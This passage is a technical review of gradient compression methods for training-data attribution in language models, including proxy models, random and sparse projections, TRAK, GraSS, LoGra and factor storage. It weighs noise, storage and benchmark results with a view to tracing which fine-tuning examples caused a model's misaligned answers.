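|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.05 | 47.35 (1B) | 48.97 (2.5B) | 47.54 (1.3B) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 45.16 | 44.12 (1B) | 47.06 (3B) | 45.65 (1.6B) |
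| Qwen3 4B | 64.69 | 63.81 (1.7B) | 65.32 (3.1B) | 64.18 (1.5B) |
| Qwen2 7B | 61.22 | 59.06 (1.5B) | 61.62 (5.8B) | 60.43 (3.3B) |

IProX beats the ready-made model in every comparison, although at the smallest size the margin for Llama is only 0.19 points. The largest proxies also beat the large model's own gradients in three of the four families. That is good for data selection, but it is a problem for attribution because it means the benchmark doesn't measure how faithfully a proxy reproduces the large model's influence scores. The main comparison also lacks a random 5% baseline, so it doesn't show how much any of these rankings improves on random selection.

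Using a proxy saves a moderate amount of time. For Llama 3.2 3B, computing influence scores on one processor took about 90 minutes with the full model, 40 with the ready-made 1B model, and 43 to 51 with IProX, including the time to build the proxy. Proxies cannot shrink indefinitely because the embedding and output matrices compress badly. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier findings that quality drops sharply once the rank falls below about a tenth of the original.

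For tracing misalignment, a proxy made from the misaligned model has a clear advantage over an existing model from the same family, which would need the same fine-tuning and might not become misaligned in the same way. But the misaligned behaviour is infrequent, and a proxy can lose it while still closely matching the large model on a 1% sample of the training data. Before using the proxy's gradients to explain misaligned answers, an investigator should at least check that the proxy also gives such answers to the fixed set of test questions.

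## Compressing gradients by random projection

A random projection compresses each per-example gradient $g$, a vector of $p$ numbers, by multiplying it by a random $k \times p$ matrix $P$. The entries of $P$ don't depend on the model or the data, whereas an adapter compresses gradients through matrices that come from training. The $k$ resulting numbers are the gradient feature, and $k$ is the projection dimension. The investigator projects the query gradient with the same matrix, then compares features instead of gradients.

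The usual justification for random projection is a 1984 result by William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss. As stated in *FlashSketch* (Dwaraknath, Kim and Pilanci, 2026), randomly projecting any $n$ vectors to about $\log n/\varepsilon^2$ coordinates very probably keeps every distance between them within a factor of $1 \pm \varepsilon$. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula, so a larger model needs no more coordinates. Going from 6,000 examples to 6 million less than doubles the number of coordinates needed.

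### How noisy the dot product becomes

Suppose the entries of $P$ are independent normal numbers with mean 0 and variance $1/k$. The dot product of two features is then the average of $k$ independent terms of the form $(w\cdot g)(w\cdot h)$, where $w$ is a vector of $p$ standard normal numbers. Rotating $w$ doesn't change its distribution, so we can place $g$ along the first axis and $h$ in the plane of the first two. If $c$ is the cosine between $g$ and $h$, and $x$ and $y$ are the first two coordinates of $w$, each term equals

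$$(w\cdot g)(w\cdot h) = \lVert g\rVert\lVert h\rVert\left(c\,x^2 + \sqrt{1-c^2}\;xy\right)$$

On average $x^2$ is 1 and $xy$ is 0, so the mean is $\lVert g\rVert\lVert h\rVert c$, which is exactly $g\cdot h$. The variance of $x^2$ is 2, the variance of $xy$ is 1, and the two are uncorrelated, so the bracket has variance $2c^2 + (1-c^2) = 1 + c^2$. Averaging $k$ terms divides this by $k$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Pg\cdot Ph\big] = g\cdot h \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Var}\big[Pg\cdot Ph\big] = \frac{\lVert g\rVert^2\lVert h\rVert^2 + (g\cdot h)^2}{k}$$

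The noise depends on the lengths of the gradients and hardly at all on how similar they are, so it is small relative to the inner product of similar gradients but can exceed that of nearly perpendicular ones. For two gradients of length 1 with a true cosine of 0.01, the noise at $k = 1{,}024$ has a standard deviation of 0.031, three times the signal, and the estimate has the wrong sign about 37% of the time. The distance guarantee doesn't help, because the squared distance between unit vectors with cosine $c$ is $2 - 2c$, and changing $c$ from 0 to 0.01 changes that distance by only 1%.

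A ranking should place the better of two examples higher. The table compares two training examples whose gradients are perpendicular, one with a cosine of 0.01 with the query and the other with a cosine of 0.

| Projection dimension | Noise in one cosine | Chance of the wrong order | Features of 6,000 examples, half precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.031 | 41% | 12 MB |
| 8,192 | 0.011 | 26% | 98 MB |
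| 65,536 | 0.004 | 4% | 786 MB |

If the two training gradients resemble each other, their errors partly coincide and their order is more reliable. A developer who wants to remove a fifth of the data doesn't need every pair in the right order. Suppose the true cosines have a spread of 0.01 and the projection adds independent noise of 0.031. If both are normally distributed, the mean true cosine of the fifth with the highest estimated scores exceeds the overall average by about 30% as much as that of the true top fifth. The ranking is still useful, but a removal test based on it would understate how well the full gradients could perform. An infrequent behaviour such as broad misalignment may well produce cosines this small.

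Averaging over queries can greatly reduce the noise. Because projection is linear, averaging the scores of $m$ queries is the same as scoring their average gradient $\bar q$, and the noise shrinks in proportion to the length of $\bar q$. If 440 query gradients of length 1 are perpendicular to one another, $\bar q$ has length 0.048 and the noise at $k = 1{,}024$ falls to 0.0015, so a training example with a cosine of 0.01 to every query scores well above the noise.

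But query gradients usually share something, if only their answer format. With cosines near 0.4, as Kim and colleagues found for a shared format, the length of $\bar q$ is always at least $\sqrt{0.4}$, so the noise never falls below 0.02, however many queries the investigator adds. The signed weights that Paulo and colleagues use should reduce this overlap. Averaging also does little to help detect a training example that is relevant to only a few queries. If it is relevant to a tenth of the 440 queries, its average signal is 0.001, which is below even the noise for perpendicular queries.

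The other way to reduce the noise is to repeat the projection with new random matrices and average the results. This is equivalent to using one projection with a larger $k$, and it takes as much storage.

### TRAK

TRAK (Park et al., 2023) treats a trained network as if it were a logistic regression, since statisticians already had a good formula for how removing an example affects that kind of model. Let $p_i$ be the probability the network gives to the correct answer for training example $i$. The algorithm runs as follows.

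1. Choose an output that behaves roughly linearly. TRAK uses $f = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which turns the usual loss $-\log p$ into $\log(1+e^{-f})$, the loss of a logistic regression. Replace $f$ with its linear approximation around the trained parameters. The network is now a logistic regression whose inputs are the gradients $\nabla_\theta f$.
2. Project each of these gradients to $k$ numbers with a random matrix, which gives a feature $\phi_i$ for every training example and $\phi(z)$ for the query. Stack the training features as the rows of a matrix $\Phi$.
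3. Solve the regression problem in $k$ dimensions. One step of Newton's method, simplified, estimates how the query's output depends on example $i$ as $\phi(z)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i$. The matrix to invert is only $k \times k$.
4. Multiply by the prediction error $1 - p_i$, so that examples the model already gets right with confidence count for little.
5. Repeat with several models, each trained on a different random subset of the data and projected with a new matrix. Average the regression part and the prediction errors separately, then multiply them.

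For tasks with more than two classes, an optional last step shrinks all scores towards zero and sets the smallest to exactly zero. For a language model, TRAK treats each predicted token as a classification and adds up the outputs.

Steps 3 and 4 together come close to an influence function. The gradient of the loss is $-(1-p_i)\nabla_\theta f$, so the weight in step 4 restores the loss gradient for the training example. $\Phi^\top\Phi$ acts as the curvature, and TRAK adds no damping to it.

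Park and colleagues originally compared TRAK with TracIn and with datamodels, which estimate each example's effect by training thousands of models on random subsets. They reported times for one A100 GPU, including the time to train the models.

| Task | TRAK: LDS, minutes | Datamodels: LDS, minutes | TracIn: LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small images (CIFAR-10) | 0.271, 20 | 0.199, 2,500 | 0.056 |
| Question–sentence pairs (QNLI, BERT) | 0.416, 640 | 0.344, 176,000 | 0.077 |
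| Large images (ImageNet) | 0.188, 2,920 | 0.145, 525,000 | 0.008 |

Datamodels can outperform TRAK with even more compute. TRAK also outperformed influence functions by a wide margin, but that baseline used only last-layer gradients because the inversion failed or ran out of memory when more gradients were included.

In a test on mT5-small, a small language model, TRAK was worse than BM25, a standard keyword search, at finding the training texts that state a given fact. But removing the texts that TRAK ranked highest and retraining reduced the model's accuracy on those facts by 34%, more than twice the effect of removing BM25's choices or the texts that state the facts. Texts that resemble an answer may therefore not be the ones the model learned it from, although this comparison covered only 50 queries.

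In TRAK's ablations, a larger $k$ improved the LDS only up to a point, after which the LDS fell. Park and colleagues suspected that a small $k$ has a regularising effect. They also found that much of TRAK's accuracy comes from using many models. Checkpoints from the same run are a fair substitute for separate runs. On CIFAR-10, 100 checkpoints from 5 runs gave an LDS of 0.329, against 0.355 for 100 separate runs. However, averaging over other runs changes the question for a developer who has one misaligned model to explain. The average describes what fine-tuning on the dataset tends to do, and this particular run may have gone differently.

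### When the projection takes longer than the gradient

A dense projection multiplies the gradient by a very large matrix $P$, which takes $2kp$ arithmetic operations. Computing the gradient of a text of $T$ tokens takes roughly $6pT$ operations for the forward and backward passes together. The projection therefore takes more arithmetic than the gradient once $k$ exceeds $3T$. With 500 tokens and $k = 8{,}192$, it takes more than five times as much.

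Storing the matrix is worse, because for an 8-billion-parameter model and $k = 8{,}192$ it would take up 131 TB in half precision, more than all the uncompressed gradients of 6,000 examples. Park and colleagues faced this problem at 300 million parameters, where a matrix with 1,024 rows would exceed 1 TB. Their software generates each random entry on demand without storing it, which made the projection over 200 times faster than generating the matrix in blocks. The entries come from a pseudo-random generator, so the same seed always gives the same matrix. *dattri-LLM* (2026), an attribution library, requires the seed to stay fixed for all gradients that an investigator will compare, since features from different matrices aren't comparable.

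Structured matrices reduce the arithmetic. The fast Johnson–Lindenstrauss transform takes about $(p+k)\log p$ operations. A sparse projection takes fewer still. In its simplest form, it assigns every entry of the gradient to one of $k$ buckets at random, gives it a random sign and adds up each bucket. That is one addition per entry, whatever the value of $k$. The result is still right on average, because the random signs cancel the products of different entries that share a bucket. Its variance is

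$$\frac{\lVert g\rVert^2\lVert h\rVert^2 + (g\cdot h)^2 - 2\sum_j g_j^2h_j^2}{k}$$

which is never higher than for the dense Gaussian matrix.

Sparse projections are hard to run efficiently in practice because graphics processors work best when they read and write memory in regular patterns. Random buckets make the pattern irregular, and many threads try to write to the same place. Dwaraknath and colleagues restrict the randomness to blocks that fit in the processor's fast local memory. Across their benchmarks, which include data attribution, their method was about 1.7 times as fast as the best earlier methods.

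### Dropping most of the gradient first

Even a sparse projection has to read all $p$ entries of the gradient. *GRASS* (Hu, Melkonian and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by discarding most of them before projecting. Its method, GraSS, keeps the same $k'$ randomly chosen entries for every example and reduces them to $k$ with a sparse projection. After backpropagation, the work depends only on $k'$. In the tests below on an image classifier with 4.8 million parameters, GraSS kept 32,768 entries, or 0.7%, and projected them to 8,192. A variant learns which entries to keep by maximising the correlation between dot products before and after the other entries are discarded.

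In a language model, forming a layer's full gradient and then discarding most of it would undo the saving from compression. FactGraSS, the version for linear layers, therefore starts by keeping a random subset of the entries of the layer's input $a$ and of its output derivative $\delta$. It takes the outer product of the two subsets, sums it over the tokens, and applies the sparse projection to the result. The main competitor, LoGra, is a two-sided projection that multiplies $a$ and $\delta$ by separate small random matrices.

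Hu, Melkonian and colleagues measured both the LDS and the seconds each method spent on compression:

| Method | Image classifier, $k$ = 8,192 | Music model, $k$ = 8,192 | GPT-2 small, 4,096 per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast transform | 0.475, 81.9 s | 0.401, 269.9 s | – |
| Sparse projection | 0.475, 17.5 s | 0.386, 21.3 s | 0.239, 136.5 s |
| Random subset only | 0.424, 0.13 s | 0.319, 0.52 s | 0.239, 5.6 s |
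| GraSS or FactGraSS | 0.455, 0.40 s | 0.376, 0.74 s | 0.236, 6.3 s |
| LoGra | – | – | 0.234, 22.2 s |

On the first two models, GraSS is hundreds of times faster than the fast transform and loses 0.02 to 0.03 of LDS. On GPT-2 the methods are practically tied, and keeping a random subset of coordinates with no projection does as well as any of them. The number of coordinates matters much more than the method used to obtain them. With 256 per layer instead of 4,096, every score in the GPT-2 column falls to between 0.10 and 0.13. An investigator who saves time with a faster projection should probably use that time for a larger $k$.

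FactGraSS saves a modest amount of total time at the scale of real fine-tuning. On Llama 3.1 8B with 4,096 numbers per layer, it compressed 73,811 tokens per second, compared with 26,863 for LoGra. But compression took only about a quarter of LoGra's running time, so the whole job of computing and saving features was just 18% faster, at 8,681 tokens per second instead of 7,367. The evidence for quality at this size is thin, consisting of one sample prompt about data privacy, for which the team removed outliers from the ten top-ranked texts and picked the most relevant of the rest.

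### Keeping a random subset and nothing else

*Toward Efficient Influence Function* (Zhang and Amiri, 2025) compresses gradients only by dropping entries. It calls this dropout, after the training technique that switches off random parts of a network. The method picks $r$ positions once, then computes each full gradient and saves only the entries at those positions. Compressing GPT-2's gradients for 1,000 texts took 9.76 seconds, compared with 453.87 seconds for the fast transform.

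Whether this is safe depends on how the gradients spread over the parameters. Estimating a dot product from $r$ randomly chosen entries, scaled up by $p/r$, has a variance of about

$$\frac{1}{r}\left(p\sum_j g_j^2h_j^2 - (g\cdot h)^2\right)$$

If two gradients of length 1 are spread evenly over all the parameters, the sum is $1/p$ and the noise is the same as for a Gaussian projection to $r$ numbers. If both gradients lie within the same 1% of the parameters, the noise is ten times as large. A Gaussian projection mixes all the entries, so this concentration doesn't increase its noise.

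The experiments are encouraging, but they mostly test easy tasks. In one, Zhang and Amiri flipped 20% of the labels in text-classification datasets, fine-tuned RoBERTa with LoRA, and checked whether influence scores identified the flipped examples. With only 16 numbers per example, dropout reached an AUC of 0.825 on one dataset, about the same as a Gaussian projection (0.823) and the uncompressed scores (0.832). If random compression to 16 numbers is enough, the wrong labels must affect the gradient very strongly. With 2 numbers per example, dropout's results varied more from run to run than the Gaussian projection's, but with 8 the difference disappeared.

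Retraining gave smaller effects. The team fine-tuned Pythia 1.4B on 2,000 texts, then retrained it without the 40% that had the highest scores. Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts new text, rose from 25.23 to 26.80, compared with 26.49 when a random 40% was removed. Removing the highest-scoring 10% had the same effect as removing a random 10%.

In another test on a 6.9-billion-parameter model with data from six sources, the highest-ranked training example came from the same source as the test example 83% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. But the sources included news, Java code and database queries, so the matches may reflect format alone.

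Zhang and Amiri also prove a lower upper bound on worst-case error for dropout than for Gaussian projection. This result is weaker than it sounds because the dropout bound doesn't depend on how many entries the method keeps, so it can't be used to choose that number. The Gaussian matrix in the proof also lacks the usual $1/\sqrt{k}$ scaling, which inflates the Gaussian bound.

*Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025), a paper on choosing data for reinforcement learning, reports that dropping gradient entries before a Gaussian projection preserved the order of dot products better than projecting the whole gradient. This is surprising given the variance formulas, since dropping entries adds its own noise.

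All these comparisons treat the full gradient as the standard, but it can itself be a poor guide. Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Select or Project?*, used 988 fine-tuning examples of a 1.2-billion-parameter model to test whether gradient cosines could pick out the original of a reworded example from five candidates. When both question and answer were paraphrased, full-gradient cosines identified the original 99.3% of the time. When the model wrote its own answer to the paraphrased question, accuracy fell to 21.8%, where guessing would give 20%. A random projection is designed to reproduce the full gradient's scores, so it can't be expected to fix this.

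Selecting the most useful weight matrices by greedy search beat both the full gradient and the projection, although the search optimised the same kind of retrieval accuracy that the test measured. The second result is the relevant one for an investigator whose queries are a model's own misaligned answers, and it suggests trying different sets of layers before increasing $k$.

### Projecting before inverting the curvature

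So far the argument has been about plain dot products. An influence function also needs the inverse of the curvature matrix, and it is now common to project first and estimate the curvature from the features. Sindlinger and colleagues did this for both of the curvature corrections they tested. With $F$ for the curvature and $\lambda$ for the damping, the method replaces $g^\top(F+\lambda I)^{-1}h$ with

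$$(Pg)^\top\left(PFP^\top + \lambda I\right)^{-1}(Ph)$$

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss result doesn't cover this formula because it bounds only how much projection changes the distances between gradients. Here the projection also changes the matrix to invert, and inversion magnifies errors in flat directions. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) derives how large $k$ has to be when $F$ is a general curvature matrix, such as the average of $g_ig_i^\top$ over the training examples.

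Without damping, the scores of training gradients are exact if the projection keeps distinct all the directions in which $F$ has nonzero curvature. If it merges any of them, no guarantee on the relative error is possible. So $k$ must be at least the rank of $F$, which for a large model is typically close to the number of training examples. A fine-tuning set of 6,000 examples would need $k$ of about 6,000, and a larger dataset would need proportionally more.

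Damping relaxes this. The required $k$ then grows with the effective dimension of $F$ divided by $\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. If $\mu_j$ are the curvatures of $F$ along its principal directions, the effective dimension is

$$d_\lambda = \sum_j \frac{\mu_j}{\mu_j + \lambda}$$

A direction with curvature far above $\lambda$ adds nearly 1 to this sum, and one far below adds almost nothing, because the damping dominates there and errors in $F$ hardly matter. Suppose 100 directions have curvature 1, 5,900 have curvature 0.001, and $\lambda = 0.1$. The effective dimension is then about 149, although the rank is 6,000. Hu, Hu and colleagues also show that a Gaussian projection can't work with fewer coordinates in the worst case. A two-sided projection must meet a similar requirement on each side, so it needs more coordinates in total for the same accuracy.

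The permitted error scales with the self-influence of the two gradients so, as before, noise can hide a score that is small relative to their self-influence.

With this choice of $F$, every training gradient lies in the space where $F$ has curvature, but the query gradient of a new text usually has a part outside it. That part contributes nothing to the true influence score, yet after projection it overlaps with the training features and adds a spurious term, which Hu, Hu and colleagues call leakage. Leakage shrinks as $1/\sqrt{k}$, but its bound grows roughly as $1/\lambda^2$ as the damping $\lambda$ gets smaller. In a model with billions of parameters and a few thousand training examples, most of a query gradient could lie outside the training gradients' space, so very light damping is risky.

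Heavy damping brings the projected scores closer to the unprojected ones, but it also removes the curvature information that motivated the correction. In tests on small image models with 5,000 training examples, an intermediate $\lambda$ gave the best LDS. Hu, Hu and colleagues therefore recommend first choosing the $\lambda$ with the best LDS on a validation set, using a large $k$, and then setting $k$ to 10 to 100 times the effective dimension at that $\lambda$. In the example above, this means 1,500 to 15,000 numbers per gradient. The interaction between $k$ and damping may also explain why TRAK, which has no damping, got worse when $k$ became too large.

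The theory doesn't yet extend to EK-FAC, which adjusts the individual curvatures and so breaks the structure that the proofs rely on. It also doesn't show whether the unprojected score predicts the results of retraining.

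## Projecting inside the backward pass

Most of the projections described so far need a layer's full gradient before they can compress it. For a linear layer there is a shortcut, because the gradient of one example is the sum over tokens given earlier, with $a_t$ for the layer's input and $\delta_t$ for the derivative of the loss with respect to its output:

$$G = \sum_t \delta_t\,a_t^\top$$

Software can shorten these two vectors first and multiply them afterwards, so it never has to form the large matrix.

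Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, turned this into a method called LoGra. It uses two small matrices, $P_{\text{in}}$ with $k_{\text{in}}$ rows for the inputs and $P_{\text{out}}$ with $k_{\text{out}}$ rows for the output derivatives:

$$P_{\text{out}}\,G\,P_{\text{in}}^\top = \sum_t (P_{\text{out}}\delta_t)(P_{\text{in}}a_t)^\top$$

The left side projects the full gradient, while the right side is computed from only the shortened vectors. The two sides are exactly equal, so changing the order of operations loses no accuracy.

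For the 4,096 × 4,096 layer of the earlier sections, with 32 numbers per side, the calculation runs as follows.

1. Multiply each token's input by $P_{\text{in}}$, which turns 4,096 numbers into 32.
2. Multiply each token's output derivative by $P_{\text{out}}$, which also leaves 32 numbers.
3. Take the outer product of the two short vectors and add up the results over the tokens. The sum is a 32 × 32 matrix, or 1,024 numbers.

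This takes about 263,000 multiplications per token, compared with 16.8 million to form the full gradient. For a model with 477 such layers, the features of 6,000 examples take up 5.9 GB in half precision, while the full gradients would take up 96 TB.

For this one layer, a dense projection to 1,024 numbers would need a matrix with 17 billion entries, or 34 GB. The two small matrices have 262,144 entries in total and take up half a megabyte. Together they act like a large projection with 1,024 rows, but the result is noisier in some cases because it is built from far fewer random numbers.

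### Add-on layers and trained adapters

LoGra needs no special code for the backward pass. Choe and colleagues attach three small layers beside each weight matrix, so that the output becomes

$$s = Wa + P_{\text{out}}^\top Z P_{\text{in}}\,a$$

The middle matrix $Z$ is $k_{\text{out}} \times k_{\text{in}}$ and contains only zeros, so the additions change neither the model's answers nor the derivatives $\delta$. The derivative of the loss with respect to $Z$ is exactly the projected gradient above. Standard software can therefore compute it for each example as if $Z$ were an ordinary, very small layer. The LogIX package adds these layers to existing training code and writes the results to disk.

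Without $Z$, the add-on has the same shape as a LoRA adapter, but LoGra compresses gradients differently. It projects the gradient on both sides at once, so it keeps only the part that lies in both subspaces. A LoRA adapter projects the gradient on one side at a time, so it also keeps parts that lie in only one of its subspaces, and at rank 32 its gradient still has 262,144 numbers for this layer.

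LoGra's projectors don't depend on training, so it works on a fully fine-tuned model without a warm-up and avoids the arbitrary rescaling of $A$ and $B$ that can reverse an adapter ranking. An investigator can also combine the two methods by applying the two-sided projection to the adapter's own matrices. Yu and colleagues did this at 16 × 16 for each matrix, which reduced 129.9 million adapter parameters to 126,976 numbers.

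### Random or principal directions

The simplest choice is to make $P_{\text{in}}$ and $P_{\text{out}}$ random. Choe and colleagues also tried deriving them from the data by principal component analysis (PCA). They average $aa^\top$ and $\delta\delta^\top$ over the training set and use the leading eigenvectors of each average as the rows of the corresponding projector.

Their argument starts from the damped influence function. If both gradients are divided by their typical size along each principal direction of the curvature, direction $j$ contributes to the score with weight $\mu_j/(\mu_j+\lambda)$, where $\mu_j$ is its curvature and $\lambda$ is the damping. The effective dimension is the sum of these weights. Directions with little curvature get little weight, so a projection can drop them with little effect on the score.

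This assumes that query gradients follow the same distribution as training gradients, which is doubtful for a query built to isolate a rare behaviour. The gradient of such a query could lie largely in directions that PCA discards.

The results for PCA are mixed even on ordinary queries. It beat random projectors on two image classifiers but did worse on GPT-2. Choe and colleagues suspected that their curvature approximation, designed for simpler networks, was a poor fit for transformers, and they used random projectors for the larger models. Nautiyal (2026), in *Traceprop*, also found PCA worse on a small transformer, with an LDS of 0.629 against 0.639 for random projectors after tuning the damping. Preparing for attribution with LogIX also took much longer with PCA. It added 148% to the time of a LoRA fine-tuning run on Pythia 1B, mostly because of the extra pass that collects the averages,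 compared with 10.7% for random projectors.

### Speed and accuracy on Llama 3 8B

Choe and colleagues compared LoGra with EK-FAC on Llama 3 8B Instruct, using one A100 GPU and a billion tokens of web text. For LoGra, they projected each layer's inputs and output gradients down to 64 dimensions each. EK-FAC's preparation takes two passes, each with its own speed.

| | EK-FAC | LoGra |
|---|---|---|
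| Preparation, tokens per second | 1,740 and 419 | 4,696 |
| Memory during preparation | 71 and 80 GB | 79 GB |
| Storage | 89 GB | 3.5 TB |
| Pairs scored per second, 4 queries at a time | 12.2 | 1,600 |
| Pairs scored per second, 256 queries at a time | – | 79,004 |
| Memory during scoring | 75 GB | 14–15 GB |

The paper's headline speedup of 6,500 times, measured in pairs of one query and one training example, compares LoGra on 256 queries with EK-FAC on 4. With 4 queries each, LoGra is about 131 times as fast. The larger figure reflects a real constraint, since EK-FAC filled the processor's memory with 4 queries. But Grosse and colleagues handle dozens in one pass by compressing the query gradients, so 4 isn't a hard limit.

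LoGra is faster than EK-FAC because it reads saved features instead of recomputing every training gradient. At LoGra's preparation speed, a billion tokens take 59 hours, so a fine-tuning set of 6,000 answers with 500 tokens each would take under 11 minutes.

The evidence of accuracy on Llama 3 itself is only qualitative. For example, when the model invented a device for controlling dreams, the top-ranked text was an article about inducing lucid dreams. Choe and colleagues had to normalise the scores because texts with unusually large gradients otherwise ranked highest. For Pythia 1.4B, many of the top-ranked texts had no visible connection with the query. Choe and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that the weaker model's answers were incoherent and that the corpus may not have contained anything relevant.

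The team could run retraining tests only on small models, where they used 128 numbers per side. In one test they removed the top-ranked examples and retrained, and in the other they measured the LDS with 100 random halves of the data. LoGra scored slightly below EK-FAC on these tests and clearly above plain dot products and, where they could run it, TRAK. This is good evidence for the method at 16,384 numbers per layer, but not much evidence for it at 1,024.

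Because the projection adds little work, it can also run during fine-tuning. Nautiyal's Traceprop records two-sided features in the training run's backward pass. It added 2.6% to the training time of Pythia 1B and 11.3% to that of Pythia 6.9B, compared with 10.7% and 27.0% for LogIX with random projectors. A batched backward pass gave the same per-example gradients as running the examples one by one. But these runs kept only 8 numbers per side, and Nautiyal could test quality only on a small transformer. On Pythia 160M, noise in the retraining test hid any difference between the methods.

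### Noise when examples share activations

Take a query and a training example with one token each, and scale all the vectors to length 1. Let $u$ be the cosine between the two output derivatives and $v$ the cosine between the two inputs. The true dot product of the gradients is $uv$. After a two-sided Gaussian projection, the score is the product of two independent estimates, one of $u$ and one of $v$. From the formula for ordinary random projection, their variances are $(1+u^2)/k_{\text{out}}$ and $(1+v^2)/k_{\text{in}}$. The variance of the product is therefore

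$$\frac{v^2(1+u^2)}{k_{\text{out}}} + \frac{u^2(1+v^2)}{k_{\text{in}}} + \frac{(1+u^2)(1+v^2)}{k_{\text{out}}\,k_{\text{in}}}$$

If the two examples have nothing in common on either side, only the last term remains. With 32 numbers per side, the noise is $1/32$, or 0.031, the same as for a dense projection to 1,024 numbers.

Now suppose the inputs are identical and the output derivatives are perpendicular, so $v = 1$ and $u = 0$. The true score is still zero, but the first term is now $1/k_{\text{out}}$, and the noise rises to 0.18, close to $1/\sqrt{32}$. Only the 32 numbers on the output side differ between the examples, so increasing $k_{\text{in}}$ hardly helps.

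Summing scores over many layers with independent projectors averages out some of this noise. With 477 equally important layers, as assumed in the table, the noise falls by a factor of about 22.

| Numbers per side | Numbers per layer | Noise, unrelated inputs | Noise, identical inputs | Features of 6,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 256 | 0.0029 | 0.0121 | 1.5 GB |
| 32 | 1,024 | 0.0014 | 0.0083 | 5.9 GB |
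| 64 | 4,096 | 0.0007 | 0.0058 | 23 GB |
| 128 | 16,384 | 0.0004 | 0.0041 | 94 GB |

With identical inputs, halving the noise takes about 16 times the storage. At 32 per side, the 488,448 numbers stored for each example are then only as precise as about 14,000 from a dense projection. If two training examples have cosines of 0.01 and 0 with the query, the projection puts them in the wrong order about 20% of the time, whereas with unrelated inputs it almost never would.

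Real examples have many tokens and will usually fall between these extremes. The output-side noise then depends on the size of $G_iG_q^\top$, where $G_i$ and $G_q$ are the full gradients of the training example and the query. This matrix is large when the inputs of both examples point in the same few directions. Answers in one style and format may well have such inputs, so a dataset of advice written uniformly is a plausible bad case.

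Hu, Hu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for influence functions that use inverse curvature. For a permitted error $\varepsilon$, their guarantee requires the total projection size to grow as $1/\varepsilon^4$ for a two-sided projection and $1/\varepsilon^2$ for an ordinary one.

The two sides can have different sizes. Projecting the output side to 128 numbers and the input side to 8 also gives 1,024 in total, and it lowers the single-layer noise for identical inputs from 0.18 to 0.10. But it would raise the noise for examples that share output derivatives, so an investigator should first check on a sample which side varies more.

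The penalty for the two-sided structure has been small in practice so far. Nautiyal measured an LDS of 0.586 for two-sided features and 0.597 for a dense projection, with a standard deviation of about 0.07 between seeds. In the GPT-2 comparison in the previous section, LoGra came within 0.005 of an ordinary sparse projection. But both tests used models trained on general data, and neither was run on examples chosen for their similarity.

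### The measured price of small dimensions

The number of coordinates has mattered much more. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) ran LoGra on GPT-2 with about 233,000 training texts and varied how far it shortened each side. The second column gives the feature sizes for a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs.

| Reduction per side | Feature for one such layer | Store | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
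| 32-fold | 24 × 96 | 36 GiB | 0.137 |
| 16-fold | 48 × 192 | 144 GiB | 0.214 |
| 8-fold | 96 × 384 | 575 GiB | 0.312 |
| EK-FAC, uncompressed gradients | – | 2 GiB | 0.394 |

Each step quadruples the store, and the second step raised the LDS by more than the first, so there is no sign of a plateau. Even the largest store falls well short of EK-FAC, which stores only its curvature estimate but took 20 hours to answer 487 queries. LoGra took 211 seconds with the largest store. (LoRIF itself keeps a low-rank approximation of each projected matrix, which makes larger dimensions affordable.)

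These results suggest that 32 × 32 features could make the ranking much less accurate, though the loss depends on the task. The projection dimension hardly mattered in Reddy and colleagues' mathematics test, and *dattri-LLM* reports that the loss depends on the model.

That test trained three models for 16 steps on 512 short texts, then repeated the run 50 times, leaving out a different text each time. The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes in loss on new texts, along with the time taken to attribute 64 queries.

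| Model | EK-FAC, 64 × 64 features | EK-FAC, full gradients | AdamW-influence, random entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.699, 15 s | 0.664, 17 s | 0.762, 28 s |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.420, 50 s | 0.434, 447 s | 0.639, 103 s |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.303, 126 s | 0.402, 3,444 s | 0.633, 170 s |

Projection did not lower the correlation on GPT-2 and barely lowered it on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but lowered it by a quarter on the 7-billion-parameter model. This only hints that larger models need larger features, because the three models come from different families and each had only one training run.

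The last column points to a different limitation of two-sided projection. AdamW-influence follows an example's effect through the later steps of AdamW, which rescales each entry of the gradient separately. A projection mixes the entries, so nobody can apply this rescaling to LoGra's features afterwards. (LESS avoids the problem by converting the adapter gradient into an Adam step before projecting it.)

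For AdamW-influence, *dattri-LLM* instead keeps random sets of entries, here ten sets of 8,192 per layer, and calculates them from $\delta_t$ and $a_t$ without forming the rest of the matrix. The higher correlations partly reflect the test, which replays the same training run that AdamW-influence follows. The method also needs the optimiser's state during training, so it can't be applied after the run if that state wasn't saved.

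### Keeping the exact factors

Software can also save the vectors $a_t$ and $\delta_t$ themselves and skip the projection. They contain everything needed to reconstruct the gradient exactly. For a layer with $n$ inputs, $m$ outputs and an example of $T$ tokens, the factors take $T(n+m)$ numbers and the full matrix takes $nm$. The factors are smaller when

$$T < \frac{nm}{n+m}$$

For the 4,096 × 4,096 layer, the limit is 2,048 tokens. An answer of 500 tokens needs 4.1 million numbers instead of 16.8 million, and an answer of 50 tokens needs 410,000. This saves useful memory during a run, but 6,000 answers of 500 tokens would still take up about 23 TB across the whole model.

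The dot product of two gradients also follows directly from the factors:

$$\langle G, G'\rangle = \sum_t\sum_s (a_t\cdot a'_s)(\delta_t\cdot\delta'_s)$$

This compares every token of one example with every token of the other. For two 500-token texts, it takes about 2 billion multiplications, while forming one of the gradients takes 8.4 billion. But each gradient has to be formed only once, and comparing two finished matrices then takes 17 million. With a large training set, using the factors therefore takes less computation for up to four queries of this length, and forming the matrices takes less for five or more. A misalignment query that combines hundreds of answers has far too many tokens for the factors to be worthwhile, so it should be summed into one matrix.

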